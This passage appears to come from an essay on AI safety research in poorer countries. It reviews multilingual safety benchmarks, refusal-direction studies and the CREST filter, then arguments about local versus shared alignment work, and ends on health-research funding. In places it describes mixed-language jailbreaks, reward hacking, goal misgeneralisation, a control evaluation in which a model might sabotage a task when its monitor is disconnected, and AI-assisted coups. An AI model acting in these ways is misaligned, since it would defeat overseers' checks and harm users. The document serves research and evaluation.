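The function σ converts the result into a probability, so a result of zero becomes 50%. Zhang and colleagues set δ, γ and τ to zero for English, so the values for the other nine languages are measured relative to English.

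Suppose a model has a θ of 1, and someone asks it for help with a burglary, a request with a β of 0 and an α of 2. In English, the formula gives an 88% chance of a safe response. If requests are generally harder to handle safely in Swahili (γ = 0.3), the chance falls to 80%. If burglary is also a particularly hard subject in Swahili (τ = 0.5), the chance falls to 60%. But if this model is more cautious in Swahili than in English (δ = 0.2), the chance rises back to 69%.

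The terms also suggest who could fix the fault. A low θ is a shared problem that the developer is best placed to address. A high τ needs someone who speaks the language and can work out what is different about that request.

The data alone cannot determine every value, because raising γ for a language fits them just as well as raising every τ in that language by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most other values of τ are small unless the data strongly suggest otherwise. This approach is reasonable but can fail. In one of their simulations, half of all requests were harder in the other languages and none were easier, and the method chose unsuitable requests more often than random selection would have. Their main finding about English does not depend on this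 step, because it also appears in the plain failure rates.

### Models that fail most in English

That finding reverses the usual pattern. Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all 4 of DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 of Claude. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek failed on only about 3% of requests overall, so its reversal matters much less in practice. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, which is closer to what earlier research would predict.

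The figure of 22 makes the reversal look more widespread than it is, because different settings of the same model behave similarly. When Zhang and colleagues counted each model once, 6 of 16 failed most in English. They then ran the same test on XSafety, another translated benchmark, and again found 22 configurations that did worst in English, this time out of 53. But this group included eight GPT configurations that weren't in the first group and lacked eight Grok configurations that were. Whether English is a model's weakest language seems to depend partly on the test, so a reversal on one benchmark is weak evidence that the same model will show one on another.

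Grok might have seemed safer in Bengali only because it did not understand the requests. To check, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini read Grok's responses in English and three low-resource languages and flag those that showed a failure to understand the language, such as replies that asked for a translation or were off-topic. It flagged about 2% of responses in the low-resource languages. Without these responses, Grok's failure rate was 22.3% in English, 16.1% in Javanese, 15.0% in Swahili and 12.5% in Bengali.

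This rules out only the most basic failures of comprehension, because the check counted any response that engaged with the subject as genuine, even if the model had badly misunderstood the details. The researchers also ran the full check only on Grok.

Translation errors can also make safeguards look weaker than they are, because a model may be answering a more innocent question than the original. Native speakers rated 945 of MultiJail's translated requests in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and found noticeable problems in 11% of them. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it up, and a question about selling drugs to children had become one about selling them medicine. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ overall, but Zhang and colleagues think serious mistranslations produced several of the largest values.

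Even a perfect translation can change how dangerous a request seems. The native speakers reviewed 30 requests with faultless translations and very large gaps. In 12 of them, they found an idea that was foreign to the local culture or sounded less threatening there, such as finding someone's US Social Security number.

The reversal might also arise because the requests were first written in English, since a request may work best in its original language. Zhang and colleagues reply that the reversal also appears on XSafety, but those requests were originally in English too. Their better argument is that this effect should make every company's models look worse in English, but some companies' models did not.

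Their results still leave work for local testers. After adjusting for each language's general difficulty, the researchers found that 44% of requests were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. In low-resource languages, models also more often refused a request on one attempt and answered it on the next. A tester who asks each question only once could easily miss this.

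### What happens in African languages

Said and Sani avoided some translation problems by having native speakers write the Hausa prompts. The prompts covered Nigerian topics, including local fraud schemes and election interference. They tested three models that were near the frontier at the end of 2025, with 240 prompts in each language. GPT-5.1 responded safely less often in Hausa (30.8% of prompts) than in English (45.4%). The other two models responded safely more often in Hausa than in English, Gemini 3 Pro by 27.9% to 25.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 44.6% to 37.1%.

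With samples of this size, the drop for GPT-5.1 is probably real, but the gains for the other two could be chance. (The paper also reports that only 18 of GPT-5.1's responses went from safe in English to unsafe in Hausa. Its own percentages imply at least 35, so the finer details need care.)

*AFRIGUARD* (2026), by Azime, Alabi and colleagues, is a much larger test that covers ten African languages, including Amharic and Zulu. A language model wrote scenarios set in particular African countries, with harmless and harmful requests for each. People from those countries checked the scenarios for realism, labelled the requests and corrected machine translations into their own languages. This produced about 2,000 requests per language, each with an English version. Both versions describe the same situation, so a difference in scores mostly reflects the language rather than the subject. GPT-5.6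 Sol judged the responses, and the scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Quality of writing, African languages | Quality of writing, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

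GPT-5.6 Luna scores almost as well on safety in African languages as in English, while Llama 3.1 8B's score falls by more than half. The judge comes from the same company as Luna and may score it too generously, but that would not easily explain why Luna's two scores are so close. A university or clinic could download and run any of the three lowest-ranked models itself, so the people with the least money may end up with the weakest safeguards.

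The last two columns help explain the first two. Azime and colleagues found that weak models often failed to help with a harmful request only because their answer was garbled or incomplete, which they call incidental non-assistance. A tester who counts every unhelpful answer as a refusal will think such a model is safe, but the next version may write better Hausa and give the harmful help.

This probably explains part of the large difference between two studies' results for Llama 3.1 8B. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, more than 90% of the model's non-English answers passed as safe because the filter checked only for unsafe content. The judge used by Azime and colleagues required an appropriate response to the risk, and the same model scored 32.2. The requests and most of the languages also differed, so the scoring method can't explain all of the difference.

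It also suggests that the danger may rise before it falls. A model that can barely process Wolof cannot help a criminal who writes in it. One that processes it moderately well can help, but may fail to detect requests it should refuse. The danger falls only once the model handles the language well enough for its safety training to carry over. Nobody has followed a single model through all these stages, but training a model further on African languages does seem to make it safer in those languages. An African-adapted version of the small Qwen model scored 50.6 for safety in African languages, against 36.0 for the ordinary version, though it lost 8 points in English.

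Filters have similar trouble. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started with questions that 155 African doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other specialists wrote to provoke bad answers. Language models used these questions to write rules for a chatbot and conversations that either followed or broke the rules, and Google Translate translated both into ten African languages. Each of 15 models then had to spot the violations, and the researchers scored them using F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed violations and false alarms.

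When both the rules and the conversation were in an African language, DeepSeek-3.1 scored highest, but its score still fell from 98.4 in English to 80.6. The NeMoGuard filter fell from an already low 36.9 to 1.4. Eleven of the 15 models scored higher when the rules stayed in English and only the conversation was in the African language. Llama 3.3, for example, scored 87.6 with English rules and 76.5 with translated rules.

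Poor translations may explain why English rules seem to work better for a Yoruba chatbot. Before Abdullahi and colleagues removed the worst translations, the Igbo conversations scored 92 out of 100 on an automatic check, while the Igbo rules scored only 43. The researchers dropped Tumbuka, a language of Malawi, because its translations were so bad. A benchmark that depends on translation software will tend to leave out the languages that computers handle worst, where safeguards are also most likely to fail.

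### Looking inside the models

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the cause of these failures inside four small models. A model represents each request internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for harmful requests in English, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. Earlier work had linked the resulting direction, which can be written r, to refusal. They then calculated r separately for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English direction reappeared in each:

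retained share = (r_English · r_local) ÷ (r_English · r_English) × 100%

The share is 100% for an identical direction, 0% for an unrelated one, and negative for an opposed one. It was below 10% in most cases. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%, while Amharic in the same model was at −7%.

This fits the idea that the models learned to refuse in English and did not generalise this to other languages. But Oppong and colleagues measured the models' internal states, not their answers, and a model could recognise a harmful request in Hausa through some other internal mechanism. Other researchers have found that the refusal direction is much the same across languages, though mostly in better-resourced ones. Someone would have to compare these percentages with the models' replies to know how much they matter.

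### What translated tests leave out

A translated test covers only the harms its original designers thought of. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tries to fix this with 25 kinds of harm for each country, based on that country's institutions, online platforms and laws. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, reports that harmful content often changes meaning in translation, so multilingual safety systems miss it. Names can cause problems too, because an English name left in a translated request makes it a mixture of two languages, as *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) points out.

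Users often mix languages, and this may be the most serious gap in translated tests. Many Indians, for example, switch between Hindi and English within a sentence. In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) summarise their earlier experiments, in which harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in plain English and about 69% of the time in mixed language. In some Arabic and Hindi cases the figure was above 90%. The weakness also appeared in messages that ordinary users had written, not only in ones designed as attacks. A benchmark with separate English and Hindi versions would not detect it.

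Banerjee and colleagues also report that when developers corrected a fact in a model in English, the correction often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. A company that fixes a dangerous medical error after a complaint in English may therefore leave the error in place for Tamil speakers. In one experiment, though, the team improved a model's safety in all ten languages tested by adjusting only about 3% of its parameters, chosen separately for each language.

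Brazilian researchers found a different kind of blind spot. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, tested whether 14 models would produce hate speech about 16 minority groups. Their benchmark, MiJaBench, has 43,961 prompts in English and Portuguese. They started from a separate collection of hateful statements in each language, because an insult may not survive translation. American racists use watermelons to mock Black people, but in Portuguese a watermelon is just a fruit. (The Portuguese collection is synthetic, so even here most of the hateful text did not come from real Brazilians.)

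The share of attacks that a single model resisted differed by up to 42% depending on the group under attack. Among the groups that appeared in both the English and Portuguese sets, models defended Black people best and disabled people worst in both languages. The gap between these two groups was about 20 percentage points in English and 9 in Portuguese. Models also protected elderly people poorly, which the researchers could see only because they included this group in the Portuguese set. The English set lacked it.

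The general problem is not unique to Brazil, and it was worse in English. Brito and colleagues also took a first step towards fixing it. They trained a small Llama model to refuse attacks on other groups, and its resistance to attacks on Native Americans, whom they had left out of the training, rose from 32% to 73%. MiJaBench has no harmless prompts, so the researchers could not tell whether the model had also started refusing innocent questions. Still, a team in Goiás that set out to test models in its own language produced a result that developers everywhere could use, so researchers do not always have to choose between local and shared problems.

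There is little evidence on how many dangerous answers translated tests miss because they lack local content. Oppong and colleagues made the closest comparison, between literal translations and versions that native speakers had rewritten to suit their culture. The two were almost the same inside the models. For Swahili in Llama, the retained share was 27.3% for the literal prompts and 27.7% for the rewritten ones.

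Results from the English parts of the African benchmarks also suggest that, so far, the language itself causes more failures than the local subject matter does. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 98.8 on African scenarios described in English. In UbuntuGuard's English version, the average error rate was 6.3% for culture and religion and 5.7% for health. Abdullahi and colleagues take this difference as a sign that models lack local knowledge, but it is tiny compared with the drop in performance from changing the language.

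That conclusion could change with better tests, since language models wrote much of the material in both benchmarks and may have left out the topics on which they have the least information. A fairer experiment would have Hausa speakers write requests from scratch, about both local and universal dangers, and have skilled translators translate them into English. Testers could then see how much the language, the subject and the direction of translation each contribute to the gap. Zhang and colleagues say that no existing benchmark is natively written, comparable across languages and free of ambiguous requests.

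### Can training on 13 languages protect 100?

If the main problem is language and not local culture, a general technical fix might make much of this work unnecessary. Bansal and Mishra (2025), of the security company Repello AI, offer such a fix in *CREST*. Their filter is small enough to run on a phone or laptop.

The filter builds on XLM-R, an older language model trained on text in 100 languages. Bansal and Mishra measured how similarly XLM-R represents these languages and sorted them into eight groups. They chose one or two languages from each group, 13 in total, and machine-translated an English set of safe and unsafe conversations into them. They then trained the filter on the result, expecting that what it learned in Hindi, for example, would carry over to Marathi and Sindhi.

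On six translated benchmarks, the larger version of CREST averaged an F1 score of 86.3 in English. In 11 low-resource languages that it had not seen in safety training, its averages ranged from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese, with Hausa at 83.9. It also did well on a test of mixed-language requests, with a score of 92.5 against 76.9 for Meta's Llama Guard 3, which is far larger. (The training languages include Swahili, which Bansal and Mishra count as high-resource. Banerjee and colleagues put it in the low-resource group.)

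Bansal and Mishra trained one filter on Assamese and another on Hindi, and tested both in Assamese. The Assamese filter scored 84.7 and the Hindi filter 83.9. In Sindhi, the filter trained on Hindi scored slightly higher than the one trained on Sindhi, 86.1 to 85.6. If this holds widely, a team that spends a year preparing safety training data in Assamese could gain less than one point over a free filter trained on Hindi.

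But the Assamese data were machine-translated from English, so the experiment shows only that translating the same English examples into one more language adds little. Bansal and Mishra had no examples written by Assamese speakers, so they couldn't test whether those would add more.

CREST's scores on natively collected tests are mixed. It scored 90.5 or more on harmful requests that people wrote directly in eight languages, and about 81 on a set from India. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, which covers offences against local norms, the larger version scored 56.8 and the smaller one 69.4. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that this weakness reflects their reliance on translation. High scores on collections of harmful requests should also be interpreted cautiously, because a filter that blocked everything would do just as well. On XSTest, a benchmark designed to detect filters that block harmless questions,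 CREST scored between 67 and 70.

XLM-R covers 100 languages, including Hausa, Oromo and Xhosa but not Yoruba, Igbo or Zulu, and Africa alone has more than 2,000. Before building a filter, speakers of the missing languages would need a base model trained on their language. Azime and colleagues started from a relative of XLM-R adapted to African languages, and their filter performed competitively with ShieldGemma, which is more than 30 times its size.

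Zhang and colleagues' formula gives another estimate of what local testing adds. They hid all the results for one language and used the other nine to predict which of its responses would be safe. Given one safe and one unsafe response, the formula ranked them correctly 87.5% of the time. In a separate test, where the formula could learn from some results in every language, including τ raised the figure from 88.7% to 93.9%. So tests in other languages already reveal most of what a translated test would find in a new one, but local results still add useful information. This applies only to translations of the same 315 requests, not to dangers missing from that list.

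A research group with little money could reasonably leave it to others to translate another general list of harmful requests and train a separate filter from it for each language. It would learn more from testing existing filters on requests that local people have written, including harmless and mixed-language ones. The smaller version of the CREST filter is free to download, and neither AfriGuard nor UbuntuGuard tested it. Running it on their tests would quickly show whether it works as well in African languages as its own tests suggest.

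Filters like CREST are also designed to catch a narrower range of dangers than many local researchers worry about. They detect harmful content, and most of the tests described here measure how models respond to requests for it. The nurses in the earlier Kano example worried about patients who ask an honest question in Hausa and get the wrong answer. A general filter would probably let through a polite, fluent reply with the wrong dose of a malaria drug.

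## Why might researchers in poorer countries work on shared problems instead?

Laboratories in rich countries have not solved misalignment, a model's pursuit of the wrong goals. A nurse in Kano can discover that a chatbot gives the wrong dose in Hausa, but that will not explain misalignment. There are four main arguments for researchers in poorer countries to work on such shared problems too. First, misalignment has the same causes everywhere. Second, a catastrophe would reach their countries as well. Third, a purely local agenda might leave the theory to foreigners. Fourth, people learn a field partly by repeating its experiments.

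### Are the causes of misalignment the same everywhere?

Ireri and colleagues want more safety testing under African conditions, but they concluded that those conditions were unlikely to produce their own kinds of misalignment. They considered each of the three things that go into training a model: a procedure for improving it, its design, and data that show which outputs are good.

Developers train AI models by optimisation. They choose a score, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise it. The score only approximates what the developers want, so the model may find a way to score well without doing the job, which is known as reward hacking. For example, a customer-service model rewarded for every call that ends without a complaint might learn to wear callers down until they hang up instead of solving their problems. The mathematics of optimisation is the same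 in every country, so a model will exploit a flawed score in Lagos just as it would in London.

Developers in Africa also use the same model designs, or architectures, as everyone else. Each architecture favours some patterns over others, which can lead to goal misgeneralisation. This happens when a model learns the wrong goal because that goal produced the same behaviour as the right one throughout training. For example, a developer might want a medical model to help patients, but the model might learn to order a laboratory test and follow the result. Nobody could tell these goals apart in hospitals with laboratories, but the model would keep ordering tests in a clinic that had no laboratory to run them.

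Data are the hardest case, because languages, values and living conditions differ. Ireri and colleagues reply that every dataset is a sample from the whole range of human behaviour, and that African data overlap with Western data in many places. When a model is used in conditions that its training data left out, a fault it already had may appear. They also argue that fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data, can change the model's behaviour but works through the same procedure, design and data.

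The argument about data is so general that it would be hard to disprove. But even a failure with the same cause everywhere can be much more common, or do much more harm, in some places than in others, so it is still useful to know where. Ireri and colleagues accept this, and expect African conditions to expose universal failures more than to create new ones.

If they are right, where researchers work matters much more for finding failures than for fixing them. The clinic without a laboratory is a good place to notice that the medical model has learned the wrong goal. A method that stops models from learning wrong goals could be developed in Nairobi or Toronto, and would help in both. A Kenyan researcher could therefore work on the method, but this argument gives her no particular reason to. She would be doing the same work as a Californian, probably with worse equipment, and wouldn't be using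 her knowledge of Kenyan clinics. A government that cared only about its own citizens might even wait for someone else to find the method.

The argument is therefore strongest for testing shared problems under local conditions. Control evaluations, for example, check whether safety measures still hold when a model deliberately tries to get around them. Ireri and colleagues suggest running them on tasks such as planning with scarce resources, which requires little or no change to existing software. A team could ask a model to share out a district's last malaria drugs while a second program watches for sabotage, and then cut the connection between the two. If the model misbehaved only when the connection was cut, the finding would matter to developers everywhere.

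### Would a catastrophe hit poorer countries harder?

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* describes six ways AI could harm these countries if it does valuable work at least as well as people do.

| Possible harm | How AI could cause it | Why these countries may be more exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty | Rich countries automate work that they now send abroad | Many economies depend on cheap labour |
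| Deadlier wars | Autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and new bioweapons let small groups do more damage | Wars recur, and foreign powers supply the weapons |
| Lasting dictatorship | Surveillance becomes cheap, and machines obey orders that soldiers might refuse | Courts and regulators are often weak |
| Manipulation | Persuasive systems know a great deal about each user | People trust technology more and have had less schooling |
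| Cultural subordination | Models spread the Western norms in their training | These countries supply little of the training data |
| Mass death | Misaligned AI pursues aims that are incompatible with human survival | The danger is worldwide, but the paper calls it especially unjust for countries that gain least from AI |

Only the last row describes a standard problem in alignment research. The other five concern what advanced AI would do in particular places, and people who know those places would have to do much of the research. The paper is therefore a better argument for studying advanced AI than for adopting foreign laboratories' questions about it.

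The evidence is also much weaker for manipulation than for war. The case about war is fairly strong, since Africa alone had around 31 conflicts involving governments in 2020. The case about manipulation relies on surveys in which people in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa said they trusted AI more than people in rich countries did, and on a study linking less education to belief in scientific misinformation. Neither tested whether a chatbot could manipulate anyone. A team could test this by having the same persuasive chatbot talk to people in Nairobi and in Leeds.

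The paper adds that governments can do little on their own. People can get around a ban on a foreign model with a virtual private network, and the data centres that run the model may be in another country. It therefore recommends expert study groups, national policies that cover highly capable AI, and coalitions to press companies and rich governments while the technology is still under development. These are mostly tasks for diplomats and officials, although they would need advisers who understand the research. The paper may also underrate domestic power, since a government that can't block a chatbot can still decide what its hospitals and police may use it for.

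*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) goes further, arguing that some of these countries could affect whether a catastrophe happens at all. Companies might train dangerous systems in data centres there. Local programmers might fine-tune a powerful downloadable model into something harmful. Developers also hire people in these countries to rate models' answers, and use the ratings to train the models. Finally, poorer countries have influenced international rules, including those on climate change and on patents for medicines.

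The first three of these depend on companies continuing to build AI in much the same way, and all of them favour large or wealthy countries. India and Singapore are the paper's leading examples. (*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, which shares a lead author with it, doesn't count Singapore as part of the Global South.) Companies are unlikely to train a frontier model in Malawi, so its influence would come mainly from joining other countries in negotiations.

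Some writers argued in 2026 that AI-enabled coups would also come first to countries that use frontier models without building them. Anyone who seizes power needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and AI could replace some of the people who might refuse. An American company might train its model not to help overthrow the American government, but give little thought to plots elsewhere. Foreign technology companies have been accused of helping with repression before. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied.

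It is far from certain that AI-assisted coups would happen first in poorer countries. A plotter can't replace many soldiers with software if the army has few drones and the ministries keep their files on paper, so a rich, automated state might be easier to capture. Researchers could easily test part of the argument by asking a model for help with the same plot in the United States, Ghana and Bolivia, and counting the refusals. If the model refused less often for Ghana, its developer could fix the fault for every country.

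### Does this work take attention from present harms?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, object to building artificial general intelligence (AI that could do almost any intellectual task). In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace the ideals behind it to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They argue that its supporters use the language of "safety" to evade accountability while building systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power. They want researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. Other critics with similar views add that fears of extinction divert attention and money from people AI is already harming.

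Whether a danger is real doesn't depend on where the idea came from. If companies do use talk of safety to avoid scrutiny, people outside those companies have a reason to learn how to test their models.

At least one study has directly tested whether talk of distant AI dangers draws attention away from current ones. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read dramatic warnings about the future remained highly concerned about current problems.

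But the experiments measured what the public in two rich countries worried about, and the critics also object to how funders and researchers spend money and time. People can worry about two dangers at once, but a small research group has limited time, so work on future catastrophes will almost certainly displace some work on present harms, and vice versa. The right balance depends partly on how much weight the funder gives to benefits abroad.

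In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment, a danger that might interest both sides. Governments and companies pay attention to ordinary people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, people could slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, even without a coup or an AI rebellion. Latin Americans who worry about dependence on foreign technology have a similar fear that their countries will lose the ability to change course.

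The two concerns call for different remedies, however. A government that feared foreign control might build its own model and run it in its own data centres. If that model then replaced most of the country's clerks and soldiers, citizens would still lose influence. Researchers could study both problems by recording each year how many welfare decisions an official reads, who supplies the software, and how much of the government's revenue comes from taxes on wages. The severe-risk framework that Ireri and colleagues proposed would exclude both problems, because the harm is not sudden.

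### Would a local agenda leave the theory to others?

The next argument comes from the Beninese philosopher Paulin Hountondji, who divided scientific work into three stages: collecting data, interpreting them through theory and experiment, and applying the results. In *On the Universality of Science and Technology* (1987), he argued that the colonies lacked the middle stage. Scientists there sent their data to the ruling country for interpretation, just as mines and plantations sent it their raw materials. After independence, African countries built universities and laboratories, but a prejudice remained that basic research was useless, too expensive, and suitable only for rich countries.

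Hountondji quotes Jacques de Certaines, a French biologist who studied partly in Dakar. De Certaines had good teachers, but they taught biology that depended on equipment Dakar did not have. Some of his classmates became schoolteachers, and those who wanted to do research left.

Alatas (2008), in *Intellectual and Structural Challenges to Academic Dependency*, describes a similar pattern in the social sciences. He calls a group of scholars academically dependent if its work can grow only as a reflection of growth elsewhere. Scholars in the dominant countries produce theories, study other countries and compare several cases, while those in dependent countries mostly collect evidence about their own country, one case at a time.

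Wiaterek and Perlo's three examples of local research could easily fit that second description. A researcher can measure AI's effects on street traders, adapt a capability test to her own culture or check a model's safety in Twi without questioning the theory behind the work. After twenty years of this, she might be the world's leading expert on Twi prompts and still have no say in what a safety test should measure.

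But Hountondji and Alatas also give reasons to distrust shared agendas. Hountondji warns that scientists in poorer countries are tempted to choose subjects that interest Western readers, because they may otherwise have no audience. Alatas uses his father Syed Hussein Alatas's term "captive mind" for a scholar who uncritically imitates Western work, including its choice of problems, and loses touch with the main issues in his own society. A team in Nairobi that studied deceptive models only because a London foundation liked the topic would be an example. In *Knowledge of Africa, Knowledge by Africans* (2008), Hountondji says that African societies should set their own research agendas, directly or indirectly.

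Hountondji did not mean that Africans should study only Africa. Many African philosophers had devoted themselves to reconstructing the traditional beliefs of peoples such as the Yoruba and the Akan. He found some of this work insightful but denied that it was their first duty. He defined African philosophy as philosophy done by Africans, including their work on Kant or mathematical logic. By the same reasoning, a Kenyan's theory of reward hacking would be African AI safety research, even if it never mentioned Kenya.

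Dependence is therefore mainly about who chooses the questions and who interprets the answers. A team studying a local subject can avoid it by trying to explain its results as well as report them. MiJaBench, by Brazilian researchers, began with hate speech in English and Portuguese and ended with evidence about how safety training carries over from one group to another.

Good theory may still go unread. According to an article in Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association, networks of scholars outside the dominant countries can produce more of their own concepts and import fewer, but find it far harder to circulate their concepts internationally. Neither Hountondji nor Alatas estimates how much harm dependence does, so a funder can't use their work to decide how much local research to give up to avoid it.

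### What do people learn by repeating others' work?

Wiaterek and Perlo advise against replicating existing efforts, but researchers may need to repeat some of the work to be able to use the rest. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue that a company's absorptive capacity, meaning its ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it, depends largely on what its staff already know. On this view, a company that pays for research gets both the findings and people who can understand other companies' findings. This may be why some companies pay for basic research even though their competitors can read the results.

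Cohen and Levinthal found signs that companies in the American chemical and electrical equipment industries spent more on research when more knowledge leaked between them, although companies are usually expected to spend less when they can easily learn from others. The result fell just short of statistical significance in one of their analyses, and they don't treat it as a direct test of their theory. Still, it suggests that using even free knowledge can require expensive preparation.

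Cohen and Levinthal also describe a danger they call lockout. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may no longer notice important developments there, and by the time it does, catching up costs more. A health ministry could end up in the same position. If nobody on its staff has ever run a safety evaluation, it can't tell whether a company's safety report is reassuring or alarming. It could hire a foreign consultant, but Cohen and Levinthal doubt that outsiders can fully replace staff who know both the subject and the organisation. One in-house expert may not be enough either, because colleagues need some background to understand the expert.

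Cohen and Levinthal argue that a company's own research matters most when outside knowledge is difficult or poorly suited to its needs. For a ministry in Malawi, research on frontier models is both difficult and poorly suited. But some results come in a form that anyone can use. A clinic can install a ready-made safety filter without understanding how its makers trained it. A country therefore needs its own researchers mainly to make judgements, such as whether the filter is good enough for its hospitals. This argument applies a theory about companies to governments, and nobody seems to have measured absorptive capacity (the ability to recognise and use outside knowledge) in AI safety.

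Repeating an experiment is probably a good way to acquire such judgement. Cohen and Levinthal cite a study of beginners learning to program from examples, who did better if they understood why the examples worked. Someone who rebuilds a published safety test has to make every decision that the paper leaves out, such as what counts as a refusal. A group in Buenos Aires trains newcomers partly this way. Other studies that Cohen and Levinthal cite suggest that people need sustained practice on one kind of problem before they can apply what they learned to another, so a two-day workshop may achieve little.

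Repeating experiments also catches errors, though the benefit shrinks quickly. Suppose a published finding has a 50% chance of being true, and a repeat experiment will confirm it 80% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. One confirmation raises the chance that it is true to 89%, a second to 98%, and a third to 99.8%, so the third team adds almost nothing. This calculation assumes that the teams make independent mistakes. If they all download the same code, they may all repeat the same error.

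This supports part of Wiaterek and Perlo's advice. A research group shouldn't repeat well-tested results as a permanent programme. It could give each new member a few weeks to reproduce one important finding, preferably one that nobody else has checked, and then have them change something, such as the language or the model. Zhang and colleagues changed the benchmark in this way and learned how far their own results depended on the test.

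Another drawback of training people in shared problems is that they may leave. In her introduction to Alatas's lecture, Kathinka Sinha-Kerkhoff reports that in some regions the best students who want academic careers always go to Western universities, and that those who earn doctorates abroad no longer want to return. She attributes this to a shortage of university jobs and the deadening intellectual atmosphere in most institutions. Laboratories in London and San Francisco will pay for the skills of a researcher who has reproduced a famous experiment on deceptive models, whereas expertise in Ghanaian welfare offices is harder to sell abroad.

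Local topics might not keep people at home. De Certaines's classmates left Dakar because they could not do serious research there, and an agenda that ruled out the most challenging problems might drive away similar people. A country can still benefit from the work of researchers who leave. If a Kenyan in San Francisco finds a way to prevent reward hacking, Kenya benefits as much as if she had found it in Nairobi. But she will not be in Kenya when the health ministry needs someone to read that safety report.

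### Can researchers study models they cannot reach?

Developers control access to their models, so a team that chooses a shared problem may be unable to study it, as Chege warned. Sienka Dounia, an alignment researcher in the ILINA Program, meets with scepticism when he asks for access, according to the African commentary in the Brookings series. Governments can also restrict access. A US rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the most advanced American models, with exceptions for 18 allies, none of them in Africa. The US government abandoned the rule within months, but it showed that access could change suddenly.

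Access became a bigger problem in 2026, when developers withheld or restricted some of their strongest models. Most researchers in rich countries couldn't use these models either, but those who work near the companies, or at a government institute that tests models before release, have a better chance of getting access. Some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so a team without access may miss them, or spend a year on a weakness that the developer has already fixed.

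Researchers can instead use downloadable models, which they can look inside, retrain and run the same experiment on as often as they like. Companies rarely allow this with their best products. Oppong and colleagues needed this kind of access for their work on Twi and Hausa. But researchers still need computers powerful enough for the work. The Brookings commentary cites a study of data scientists on Zindi, an African online platform, in which only 1% had specialised AI chips on site and another 4% paid to use them over the internet. The rest relied on ordinary laptops or on free services with tight limits.

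The commentary suggests that African researchers could specialise in evaluations that companies lack, such as tests in African languages or simulations of African conditions, and ask for access to models in return. Their local expertise would then give them a way to work on shared problems. The bargain is fragile, because a company can lose interest once it has the test, and the companies that promised in New Delhi to improve their own multilingual testing may eventually need less help. A team would be better protected if it secured access and the right to publish its findings in writing before handing over its prompts.

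## What happened when health and farm research faced the same choice?

Health researchers and crop breeders in poorer countries faced this choice decades before AI researchers did. Their experience mostly favours a division of labour in which an international centre develops methods that many countries can use, while each country tests those methods locally and studies problems specific to it. The evidence is stronger for farming than for health, partly because a harvest is easier to measure than the effect of a health study.

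### How little research money reached poor countries' diseases

In the late 1980s the Commission on Health Research for Development, an independent international body, studied how research could improve health in poorer countries. In its 1990 report, *Health Research: Essential Link to Equity in Development*, it estimated that the world spent $30 billion on health research. Only about 5% of this, or $1.6 billion, went to the health problems of developing countries, although these countries accounted for 93% of the years of life lost to early death. By those figures, the world spent more than 200 times as much on research for each year of life lost in rich countries as for each year lost in poor ones.

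That ratio exaggerates the neglect, because some research has spillovers. Heart disease kills people everywhere, and a treatment that a Swiss company develops for Swiss patients may later save Ghanaians. But few people catch malaria in Switzerland, so spillovers helped people with tropical diseases much less.

Others later shortened the finding to the "10/90 gap", meaning that less than 10% of research money went to 90% of the world's health problems. *Fulfillment of the Brazilian Agenda of Priorities in Health Research* credits the Global Forum for Health Research with the phrase. The gap may have narrowed since. *Global Cardiovascular Research Output, Citations, and Collaborations*, which covers 1999 to 2008, describes a modest improvement in research on heart disease and strokes. It measured publications, though, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the Commission's spending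 figures.

Rich countries also spent most of their share of the money at home. They supplied $950 million of the $1.6 billion, but only $150 million of their contribution went to the countries whose diseases it was meant to address. The other $800 million, about half the total, paid for researchers in rich countries. Hountondji had complained about a similar arrangement three years earlier.

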